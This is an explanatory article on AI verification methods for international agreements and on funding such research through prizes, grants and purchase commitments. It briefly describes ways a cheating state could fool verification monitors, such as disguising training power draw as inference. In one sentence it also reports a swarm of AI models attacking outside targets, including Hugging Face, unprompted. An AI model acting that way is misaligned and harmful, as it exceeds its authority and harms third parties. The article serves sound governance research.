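# Prize competitions for AI verification research

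## What AI verification is and why prizes have been proposed for it

AI verification is a set of methods for checking another party's claims about how it trains or runs AI, without gaining access to that party's secrets. These secrets are mainly training data, code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could be copied and run by a thief. The field is young and few people work on it. In 2026, several authors proposed speeding it up with prizes, meaning money a sponsor promises in advance to whoever solves a stated problem.

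Suppose two rival states agree that a large data centre in each country will only run finished models (called "inference") and will not train new ones. The same chips can do either job, so counting chips would not show whether a state was complying. Each state has a reason to cheat, since a state that secretly kept training would end up with better models than a rival that stopped. Neither will let the other's inspectors read its models' weights or see what its ministries and companies type into them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state whose data centre is being examined the prover and the state doing the checking the verifier, so each state in this example is both.

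Engineers in the field want to be able to prove something close to this. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification prototypes, lists sample claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the first being that a set of chips is doing inference and no training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification more broadly, to include claims about the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the uses of a model after release. Under this definition, checking must not compromise the system's security or its owner's proprietary information. That condition makes the problem hard, because without it the two states could exchange inspectors and give them full access to their facilities.

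In computer science, "verification" more often means formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or chip design meets its specification. This differs from AI verification because a proof that inference software has no bugs doesn't show whether the prover ran that software. Formal proof could still help with AI verification, since the verifier's own meters and programs must not contain holes that a cheat could use. AI verification also doesn't test whether a model is safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can confirm that a developer kept to a technical rule and still need a separate analysis of whether the rule does any good.

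### How one state could check the other

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The verifier has to establish that the prover's declared uses of computing power are real and comply with the rules, and that the prover has no undeclared uses. In the example, the prover might hand over a protected log showing that its chips served a particular model all week. The verifier needs to know that the log is true, that it covers every chip in the building, and that there is no second building. Finding a second building mostly depends on satellites, intelligence agencies and people who track chip sales. The techniques below deal with the building that both sides know about.

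Telemetry means measurements taken from a running data centre, such as power draw, temperature or network traffic. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains in a 2026 report that training tends to use more power than inference and to draw it in large coordinated peaks, because so many chips work in step, while inference can draw less power and draw it more evenly. A verifier could therefore use a meter on the supply cable to get a fair idea of which job is running, without any weights leaving the data centre. Inferring the kind of computation from such readings is called workload classification. However, a prover can shape its power use so that training looks like inference, and IFP considers it an open question whether the method would still work in that case.

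Attestation is a chip's signed report of which code or model it is running. Recent Nvidia chips offer a version of it as part of "confidential computing", a feature that also shields data from outsiders while the chip processes it. The verifier has to trust the chip's designer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing keys. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, judges this probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. In the two-state example, the prover is such an attacker and has the chips in its own building.

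Recomputation means re-running a small random sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. IFP compares it to a tax audit, where the chance of being audited deters cheating even by people who never are. The prover first issues a cryptographic commitment for each job, a short string that identifies the data without revealing them, so that it cannot alter its records afterwards. The verifier later picks a few jobs, the prover produces the underlying data, and the verifier uses the string to check that the data have not changed. Harack and colleagues propose doing the checking inside a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. One practical problem is that chips adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different answers, so even an honest prover's results may not match exactly.

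Recomputation alone would also miss a training run that the prover never declared. Baker and colleagues would use the power meters to detect such a run, because if the building used more electricity than the declared jobs account for, something else was running.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, which reveals nothing else. The prover could use one to show that a certain output came from a certain model without revealing the model, and the verifier would not have to trust the prover's chips. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it held with the Center for AI Safety in May, producing such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, though several groups have narrowed the gap in the past two years.

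Tamper-evident equipment is built so that physical interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. The power meter needs to be tamper-evident because it sits for months in a building full of the prover's own staff. A red team is a group brought in to attack a system to find its weaknesses; here, its members play the cheating state. Even if a meter classifies honest workloads perfectly, it has passed only an easy test, because nobody was trying to fool it.

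None of these is strong enough today to support an agreement between great powers. Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually become confident in the combination, but they expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

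### A very small field

IFP writes that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, a figure best read as an order of magnitude. The May workshop drew over 100 researchers and engineers, but it ran alongside a major computer security conference and covered neighbouring subjects such as confidential computing and model auditing, so attendees did not necessarily work on verification. An earlier workshop in Berkeley, which the Future of Life Institute initiated, had about 40 participants. One of them called the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding" in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Perrigo (2026) described it for TIME as "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

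The cost of hardware is part of the reason. IFP estimates that a single state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototyping perhaps tens of millions. Few university laboratories can afford to buy a rack to study how its power meter could be defeated.

Nobody knows how much work remains. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted gave estimates for hardware for verification between states that ranged from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and deploy devices outside the chip after perhaps as little as several months of focused effort, and that states could have a robust system within a few years if they were serious about it. Such a wide range of estimates makes it hard for a funder to decide which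 team or approach to back.

### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. Its page showed 1,171 signatories in late July, and IFP later reported over 1,300. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. They argued that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

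The statement relates to verification through the competitive pressure it describes, though it does not use the word or call for a pause. A promise to slow down does little to reassure a rival who cannot check it. Fortune (2026) reported the same reasoning at the time, saying that companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown was happening and hold everyone to the same rules.

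In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The essay gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident that summer a swarm of OpenAI's models had attacked outside targets, among them the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone having asked them to. Amodei proposed three steps:

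1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

The first step is a form of verification, but it relies on people the company has let in. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to admit the other's evaluators to its most sensitive data centres on those terms. The technical methods matter most for the third step.

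People disagree about how much verification tools matter. The title of AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* implies that the obstacle is political, but the article describes sceptics who think countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets. Participants in the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much a finished, battle-tested system would sway political leaders. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise, argues that a treaty to stop training could be policed today, but probably only by shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. IFP reasons similarly, warning that without better technology "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.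 If that is right, the tools would reduce what states must give up under an agreement, and the two states in the example could stop training while still using the models they already have.

### The proposal for prizes

The usual way to pay for research is a grant. A funder picks a team and pays it before the work is done, and if the work fails the money is gone. An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for reaching a stated goal. The sponsor need not know who will succeed or how, and pays only for success; the contestants carry the cost of failure. (Honours for past work, such as the Nobel Prizes, are something else.)

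Contests were mentioned in the verification literature before 2026, but only briefly. Harack and colleagues suggested "contest-like incentives such as bug bounties" (payments for reporting flaws) to find problems in verification proposals. Baker and colleagues listed a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as one possible form of red-teaming. Both ideas involved finding flaws in designs that someone else had already paid for.

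IFP wants prizes to pay for building as well. Its report contains 23 recommendations, six of them on verification. The central one is an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which industry would lead jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST. The consortium would decide what needs checking and by when, make direct grants, arrange shared test hardware and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also asks for research programmes at two federal funders, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, because it considers the matter urgent enough to try several approaches at once. It proposes prizes alongside these grants and programmes.

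Recommendation 9 is for prize competitions funded by philanthropy and led by CAISI, which existing US law on federal prizes would allow. IFP argues that prizes suit technical problems with a clear goal and no obvious best team or method, and that they spare the funder a large loss when an ambitious attempt fails. It also argues that prizes lend prestige to a problem and attract talent. That may be the strongest reason for a field of about 50 people, though IFP gives no evidence for it.

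The competitions would take two forms. Light prizes would pay whoever credibly solves a well-specified problem, such as workload classification or faster cryptographic proofs. They would be quick to launch and open to a broad range of entrants because the sponsor would not supply hardware or money up front. The adversarial grand challenge would admit only a few teams, give them budgets and small clusters of real AI chips, and reward them for cheating on mock agreements without getting caught or for catching other teams that cheat. IFP does not specify an amount of money for either form.

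A meter that wins an American government contest still has to satisfy the other state's engineers, who may well suspect a hidden back door. IFP concedes that US involvement could lower foreign confidence in the technology, and that other governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but it decides that speed probably matters more. That may be the right choice for a prototype, but it postpones the problem of trust, which would have to be solved for an agreement to work.

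As of early December 2026, there was no sign in the news that AIVEC or any of its prizes had been launched. The proposed consortium has a different purpose from NIST's existing AI Consortium, which predates IFP's proposal. NIST has reorganised its consortium into six task groups on testing and measurement.

Current work relies on other kinds of support. The organisers of the May workshop offered quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving advertised an incubator for people who want to found organisations in the area. IFP itself was inviting project proposals, with a $10,000 honorarium for each winning plan and no requirement to build a working device. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia chips. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes installing verification equipment on a working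 cluster at a government-funded research institute. The institute's own red team sets the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. According to IFP, Lucid is also helping to develop the idea of the grand challenge.

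## How prizes pay for research, compared with grants and purchase commitments

Suppose a foundation has $1 million and wants software that can tell training from inference using a data centre's power readings, even when the operator is disguising the load. It could pay for the work with a grant, a contract, a prize or an advance market commitment. These differ in who chooses the researchers, who loses money if the work fails and when the foundation pays.

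With a grant, the foundation pays its chosen team up front, and the team owes an honest effort and perhaps a report. With a contract, the foundation also chooses the team, but the team must deliver something specific and is usually paid in instalments as it meets milestones. If the foundation agrees to cover the contractor's costs, it still pays when the work fails, whereas under a fixed price the contractor absorbs any overrun.

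With an inducement prize, a funder pays whoever reaches the goal. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a stated quantity of a product at a stated price if someone develops it. Under an AMC, the funder pays only as the developer delivers the product, so the developer has to finance a production line as well as the research. Economists call grants and contracts "push" funding, and prizes and purchase commitments "pull" funding.

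| | Who chooses the researchers | Who bears the cost of failure | When money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | The funder | Before the work |
| Contract | The funder | Either side, depending on the price terms | During the work, usually at milestones |
| Prize | Researchers choose themselves | Researchers | After someone reaches the goal |
| Advance market commitment | Developers choose themselves | Developers | As the developer delivers |

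CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counted 607 prize competitions that the US federal government sponsored between 2020 and 2025. It puts the shift of risk from sponsor to entrants first among their advantages. But failed attempts still cost money, and people who expect to bear that cost will want a larger purse before they enter.

### What the funder has to know

Wright (1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*. Economists have since treated the choice among them largely as a problem of information.

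With a patent, the government doesn't need to know what an invention is worth or who might make it. Inventors who think they have something valuable risk their own money and recover it by charging a monopoly price. The loss falls on customers who would have paid what the product costs to make but can't afford the monopoly price. A prize avoids that loss because the sponsor can let everyone use the result, but the sponsor has to choose the sum, which requires a fair idea of what the result is worth. Researchers still decide for themselves whether to try, so the sponsor benefits from what they privately know about their own chances. With a contract, the sponsor controls how many teams work on the problem and can prevent them from duplicating work, but it has to judge each team's costs and prospects from outside.

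*Prizes vs Patents*, an online guide to this literature, concludes that no mechanism is best in general, and that prizes do well for inventions that are valuable to society and easy to define. Maurer and Scotchmer, in *Procuring Knowledge*, likewise hold that the mechanisms can be compared only within a particular creative environment. They add that much research has both public and private sponsors, and that this makes sense in some circumstances.

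Patents are a weak incentive for AI verification research because a patent is worth little without buyers, and IFP considers the technology too far from commercial use for industry to develop it alone. Choosing between a prize and a grant is harder. If barely 50 people work in the field, a well-connected funder may already know most of the plausible grantees and could ask them what they need. A prize would then be useful mainly for attracting people the funder doesn't know, such as a power engineer or a chip-security specialist who has not thought about treaties.

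### What a $1 million prize buys

Suppose the foundation offers a prize V. Each of n teams spends c on an attempt and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If several succeed, the foundation picks one of them at random and pays it the whole prize.

The chance that every team fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The foundation pays V in exactly those cases. Since the teams are identical, each can expect an equal share of that payout:

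expected income per team = V(1 − (1 − p)^n) / n

If V = $1 million, p = 0.1 and c = $50,000, a lone team would expect to win $100,000, twice its cost, so others have a reason to join. With 16 teams, each expects about $50,900, slightly more than its cost. A 17th team would reduce this to $49,000, below cost, so it stays out. The 16 teams spend $800,000 in total, there is about an 81% chance that at least one reaches the goal, and the foundation expects to pay about $815,000.

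The foundation could have bought the same 81% chance with sixteen $50,000 grants, for $800,000, so the prize did not make the research cheap. But with a prize, the foundation pays nothing in the 19% of cases where every team fails, and it did not have to find the 16 teams itself. The prize also filtered out teams that doubted their own chances. A team that privately puts its chance at 2% can expect at most $20,000 from the contest and will not enter, while a grant committee reading its confident application might well fund it.

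Free entry can also bring in too many teams. Suppose the software is worth $1 million to the foundation. A seventh team raises the chance of success by 5.3 percentage points, which is worth $53,000 and covers the team's cost. An eighth adds 4.8 points, worth $48,000, which is less than its cost. The last nine teams enter anyway, because part of what each hopes to win is money that another team would otherwise have collected. A prize of about $680,000 would draw only seven teams, with a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. If the software were worth $2.5 million to the foundation, all 16 teams would be worth having. The right purse therefore depends on the value of the result. Wright's sponsor has to know this value, but it is very hard to estimate for a device that might one day support a treaty.

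The example makes prizes look better than they are, in two ways. First, it assumes that teams don't mind risk. Each of the 16 has only about a 5% chance of winning, and most people would want better odds before spending $50,000 of their own money. Second, it assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 16 teams try the same idea, they will tend to fail together.

Hardware costs greatly increase the purse needed. If entering requires a $3 million rack of AI chips, even a lone team with a 10% chance of success needs a $30 million prize to break even, and a second team would stay out at that purse. The foundation would then have promised $30 million for a 10% chance of success. Getting back to 16 teams and an 81% chance would take a purse of about $60 million, most of which would in effect reimburse the entrants for 16 racks. It would be much cheaper for the teams to share one rack.

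### Why a funder might turn entrants away

So far each team has spent a fixed amount. Real teams decide how hard to work, and the number of rivals affects that decision.

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, points out that research is hard to contract for because a sponsor often can't observe how much effort researchers put in, and a court can't judge the quality of the result. A tournament avoids this problem because the sponsor fixes the prize in advance and then only has to decide which entry is best. In Taylor's model, firms pay for each attempt, each attempt yields a result of random quality, and a firm stops when it has something good enough or runs out of time. Taylor concluded that a sponsor should restrict entry, because each firm works less hard as the number of competitors grows.

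Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, put the ideal number of firms at two in a broad range of cases. If m identical firms compete for a prize P, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the research done, each expects a profit of P/m² before start-up costs. The sponsor can charge an entry fee that leaves each firm just enough to cover its start-up costs. The sponsor's net payment is then the cost of the research plus m sets of start-up costs. For a given amount of research, every additional firm just adds another start-up cost, so the cheapest contest has two firms, the minimum needed for competition. Real firms differ, and Fullerton and McAfee therefore propose auctioning the places to attract the most capable.

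Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also conclude that the sponsor should invite two suppliers, but by a different argument. In their model, each supplier innovates and then names the prize it wants for its result. If one supplier is clearly more efficient, the sponsor should handicap it. Otherwise the weaker supplier has little reason to try, and the stronger can win without much effort.

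More recent theory has weakened the case for small fields without overturning it. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) shows that if teams can make as many attempts as they like, total spending on research always equals the prize, however many teams enter and whatever the spread of results. Suppose the prize is $1 million and each attempt costs $50,000. With two teams, each keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 10%, which takes ten attempts on average. With ten teams, each stops once it gets a result in the top half, which takes two attempts on average. Total spending averages $1 million in both contests. The winning entry beats about 97% of possible results on average with two teams, and about 95% with ten. The difference is small enough that a sponsor with any other reason to want many teams could ignore it.

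Ozdenoren and Erkurt also correct an error in Taylor, whose derivation left out one effect of adding rivals. When teams can make only a limited number of attempts and each is cheap, adding a rival at first makes every team demand more of its own work. Discouragement still outweighs this effect once attempts are expensive or there are very many teams. With limited attempts, having more teams can also be better for the sponsor if a rare result is far better than a typical one.

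Apart from Che and Gale's, these models assume that all teams draw their attempts from the same distribution, so one team's ideas are no different in kind from another's. That assumption may not hold for verification problems. One team might try to detect training from the power signal while another uses network traffic, and the sponsor gains from having both approaches.

### Evidence from programming contests

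*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested these ideas on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to write short pieces of software. In its regular contests, entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and an automatic test suite scored their code. TopCoder split the several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20, and each person competed mainly against others in the same room. The number of rivals varied between rooms working on the same problem, partly because some people signed up and never appeared. The study used 9,661 such contests over 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, and nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people.

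Boudreau and colleagues separated problems that drew on one field of knowledge from those that drew on several. A one-field problem usually has a standard method. One such problem was to calculate how far a stack of playing cards can overhang a table. The mathematics is known, and 82% of submissions were correct. A problem about passing and shooting in three-a-side basketball combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it submitted code that passed.

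The table gives the estimated change in score for each additional rival in the room. For scale, the average score was about 283 points and the average winning score about 314.

| | Average score | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Problems in one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems spanning several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The typical entrant did worse throughout when there were more rivals, as Taylor would predict. But a sponsor mostly cares about the winner, and on problems that were harder to place in one field, the extra chance of one excellent answer outweighed the loss of effort. Five more rivals would raise the winning score on those problems by only about 11 points on a base of 314, and would lower it by about 27 on a one-field problem.

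Workload classification draws on electrical engineering, machine learning and computer security, and nobody knows the best approach, so it looks more like the basketball problem, which favours letting many teams enter. But the TopCoder data on going from 15 rivals to 20 is weak evidence for the effect of going from two to five, which is the relevant range when each team needs a cluster. TopCoder entrants also had no equipment to buy and lost at most an afternoon's work.

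Other studies suggest that the response to rivals depends on the entrants and how many there are. In a later set of 755 TopCoder contests, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that most people did worse as they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. Gross (2018) found in *Creativity Under Fire* that some competition pushed designers in commercial logo contests to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier ones, but heavy competition made them give up. A sponsor running an open verification prize should probably worry less about the number of entrants than about whether the strongest teams still think they can win.

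### Promising to buy: the pneumococcal vaccine

A prize produces one winning device. If states wanted meters in hundreds of data centres, someone would also have to manufacture them, and a purchase commitment pays for that. The main test of purchase commitments so far has been for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries when donors took up the idea.

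*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the terms of a purchase commitment for vaccines. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers competed for ten-year supply contracts with the price capped at $3.50 a dose. The designers projected a need for 200 million doses a year, and each firm earned a share of the fund equal to the share of that need it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each committed at first to 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. This was paid as a subsidy on top of the price of their early doses.

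Tying the subsidy to capacity addresses a problem that Kremer and colleagues had identified. If donors only added a subsidy to each dose, a single manufacturer could build a small plant and still eventually collect the whole fund, since a larger plant would only bring the money in sooner. More generally, *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) describes an AMC as a remedy for "hold-up", in which a firm spends heavily on research and a factory, and the buyer, knowing that the money is already spent, then bargains the price down. A firm that foresees this invests too little or does not start. Hold-up would be severe for verification equipment, because the likely buyers are a few governments and very large companies.

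By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and by 2018 nearly half of their young children were getting the full course. Kremer and colleagues report that it immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, the vaccine cost about $83 for each year of healthy life it saved.

It is harder to say how much of this the AMC caused. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped to design the scheme, concede that they lack a valid counterfactual. Their closest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have had the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had followed the slower path. But this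 is only one comparison between two diseases, and manufacturers, prices and demand may have differed for other reasons. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of public reviews of the paper, names robustness checks on the estimates as an obvious next step.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) disputes what the money was for. In its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), MSF pointed out that Pfizer and GSK, which received most of the $1.5 billion, already had vaccines close to market when the scheme opened. It called for close scrutiny before governments copied the model for Covid-19 vaccines. Activists also argued that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one firm would probably have taken less, since both later continued supplying doses at $2.90, but they argue that paying too little would have been a worse mistake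 than paying too much. On one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the firms would refuse the lower price.

MSF's point about timing seems correct. Kremer and colleagues also call the vaccine a "technologically close target", since versions suited to poor countries were already in late trials. The AMC helped get factories built and perhaps sped up supply, but it is poor evidence that a purchase commitment can bring about an invention. Verification devices are much further from being ready. Kremer and colleagues suspect that AMCs for distant targets might do more good overall, but they expect politics to favour close ones, because firms with a nearly finished product lobby harder and politicians want results while they are in office.

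For distant products they also recommend a market test, in which the eventual user pays part of the price, so that donors don't subsidise something that meets the specification but nobody wants. An advance market commitment (AMC) for verification could do the same by requiring data-centre owners to pay part of the price of each device and to install it. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, reviewed the pneumococcal scheme and similar purchases under Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme. They think AMCs are very promising but need to be combined with other measures.

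### Delaney's case for AI safety prizes

In July 2026 the researcher Oscar Delaney applied this economics to AI safety in the essay *AI safety prizes*. Delaney argues that prizes work when the winner is hard to predict, a solution is easy to check, and publicity is possible and welcome. On that basis, Delaney thinks verification of computing power is probably the most promising category. People in the field can describe in technical detail things they are confident would help, which Delaney doubts anyone can do for aligning AI with human intentions. Delaney mainly suggests an advance market commitment (AMC) for a set number of devices that would restrict an existing data centre to inference, or a simple prize for a working prototype that meets stated standards of cost and quality.

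Delaney also argues that prizes suit donors who recently became rich from AI. Some researchers and organisations would risk their reputations by taking grants from an AI company's leaders, and a prize with published criteria and independent judges reduces that risk. Advanced AI might later help judge entries, whereas assessing grant applications takes experts' time now.

The boldest of the reasons is that a donor can invest the prize money until someone wins it. If the money doubles by then, $1 million set aside today pays for a $2 million prize, and Delaney thinks it could easily more than double. A reader replied that this works only if the donor expects better returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, an entrant values £2 million next year no more than £1 million now, and will want the prize to double as well.

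The reader is right about the general case, but investing the prize money until it is paid out could still bring some gain. A donor may hold shares in a private AI company that entrants cannot buy, and a salaried academic may not mind waiting. A startup, however, would need a larger purse to compensate its own investors, who want high returns. Delaney notes that the fund behind a prize should carry a very low risk of bankruptcy. Shares that might double in value also carry a risk of large losses, so money safe enough to back a binding promise will seldom earn the returns that make waiting attractive.

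The essay describes several drawbacks of prizes. If the goal is badly worded, entrants may satisfy the wording but miss the purpose. A large prize may draw people away from more important work or pay for work that would have happened anyway. Teams competing for a single prize have reason to hide early results, useful tools and failed approaches from one another, so they repeat each other's intermediate steps. In the worked example, 16 teams might each spend the first $20,000 recording power traces from the same kind of server.

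To counter secrecy, Delaney proposes interim prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found. For the power-reading contest, the foundation might pay early for the best published set of disguised training runs, which every team could then use. Splitting the prize money need not reduce effort much. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model with unlimited attempts, dividing a fixed budget among several ranks leaves effort unchanged as long as last place earns nothing. A sponsor could therefore also require runners-up to publish in return for their prizes. However, a team that sees a rival far ahead may give up. The model does not cover this because its teams never see each other's progress.

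Some capable entrants can't afford to work for months on the chance of a prize, or are too cautious to try. Delaney suggests combining push and pull funding to keep them in the competition. In the worked example, a grant of $25,000 to each of the 16 teams would halve what they have at stake, and a prize of $500,000 would then be enough to keep them all in. The foundation's expected total cost barely changes, at about $807,000. But the foundation would lose the $400,000 in grants if every team failed, and it would have to choose the 16 teams, which reintroduces some of the guesswork that a prize avoids. IFP's light prizes use only pull funding, while its grand challenge combines the two.

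Delaney also posted the essay on a forum, under the name OscarD. A commenter named Austin, who has helped run an essay contest, argued that people who like prizes underestimate "deal flow", the supply of good entrants. Austin said organisers have to seek out likely contestants, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback, and thought the size of the prize mattered much less. Austin wrote that the book-review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten had been very good at finding talented writers, while some very well-paid essay prizes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had been less impressive. Another commenter, Chris Leong, answered that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

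Other evidence supports that organiser's impression. CSET found that federal competitions did not always need large awards to attract good participants, including major companies. The Food and Drug Administration ran six of the competitions in CSET's sample without a cash prize. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests paid cash, and its executives saw little difference in performance between these and the rest. Employers such as Google used TopCoder ratings in hiring, so a good result could help contestants get jobs even when there was no cash prize.

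Most of these were contests that a person could enter with a computer and some spare time. A light prize for classifying recorded power readings would be a similar contest in verification, and its organisers might do better to spend part of the prize money on finding and helping entrants. If an entrant needs a $3 million rack, recruitment won't be enough, and someone has to provide or pay for the hardware.

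## What past innovation prizes achieved

Economic models show why a prize might attract good researchers, but not whether prizes speed up technology in practice, which few people have tested. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed the literature and found only one study, on English farm machinery, that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation.

### A century of farm machinery

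The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show in a different town almost every year and gave prizes for new machines. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it wanted and what it would pay. At the trials, reapers had to cut a real harvest, and an instrument measured how hard the horses had to pull each plough. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 and matched them with British patents.

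They sorted the patents by type of machine and checked whether a type attracted more patents in the years when the Society offered prizes for it. From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle: machines for tillage and drainage one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops for market and food for cattle in the third. The comparison would be misleading if prizes tended to fall in years when inventors were already busy improving those machines, but that is unlikely because the Society set the cycle in advance.

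Brunt and colleagues found no detectable effect of cash or medals on the number of patents over the whole century. In the rotation years, however, each additional medal on offer was associated with about 8% more patents for that type of machine, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the cash was associated with an increase of less than 1%. The increases for medals were larger among patents that their owners thought worth a £50 renewal fee, at 18% for a medal and 23% for a gold medal.

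These results are fragile. Some lose statistical significance when the analysis controls for cash offered at the same time. The Society also announced only 16 gold medals in the 91 years for which both prize lists and results survive, so the gold-medal figures depend on few events.

Still, it makes sense that medals did more than money. The typical cash prize was worth about a third of the sale price of a single machine, so it could not have paid for developing one, but a winner could advertise the Society's approval to farmers. The pattern of entries is consistent with this. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by about 23%, but making each prize larger did not raise them.

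The Society also spent far more on testing than on rewards. Its cash awards averaged roughly £150 a show, while the trials cost £2,000 a year by an 1878 estimate. A sponsor of verification prizes should expect something similar, because testing whether a meter can be fooled costs much more than paying its inventor a prize.

A prize might also just move inventors from one machine to another. Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered or patented repeatedly, found that prizes did not make them measurably more likely to switch, and concluded that switching could not explain the rise in patents. In the abstract of another version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) more cautiously attribute part of the rise to redirected effort. Some inventors may also have delayed patenting until the year of the show, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

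### The prizes that good inventors avoided

In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) studied an older body, the Royal Society of Arts, and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Between 1754 and 1782 the society advertised almost 6,000 prizes and paid out about a third of them. It paid £28,000 of the £150,000 on offer, although the larger figure counts some unclaimed prizes again each year. Its committees were poor at guessing what industry needed. In 1795 they offered prizes for spinning wheels, decades after machines had taken over spinning.

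The society would not reward patented inventions and made winners give up any claim to a patent, so people with something valuable to sell stayed away. John Morris, a carpenter, turned down 20 guineas for an improved window shutter because he preferred to patent it. Samuel Clegg patented a very profitable gas meter in 1815, and the society gave its gold medal to someone else for a small improvement on Clegg's design. In a sample of about 2,500 awards, only 15% were for something that could be patented. The medals also tended to go to technologies with relatively few patents up to 1890. Khan concedes that this last pattern could have other causes, but thinks the main one is that the prizes attracted inventions the market did not want.

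The agricultural society let inventors hold a patent and a prize for the same machine, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Challenge Works (2026), which designs and runs prizes, reports that most contests now also let entrants keep their intellectual property. This creates a difficulty for AI verification, because a rival state will want to inspect every detail of a device before trusting it. But if a sponsor requires winners to publish everything, a firm that could sell its design to data-centre owners may not enter.

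### What the counts leave out

*Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a partial count of how many prizes have been won. Its table covers six X Prizes, the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, five other prizes and a series of flying prizes from the *Daily Mail*. Excluding the *Daily Mail* prizes, it lists seven as won, 11 as still open and none as having expired without a winner.

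The list probably overstates how often prizes are won. The researchers spent only 10 to 12 hours searching, included the prizes they could find and described the project as incomplete. The table omits the Google Lunar X Prize, which had expired four years earlier. People write more about prizes that somebody won, so a quick search will mostly turn up winners.

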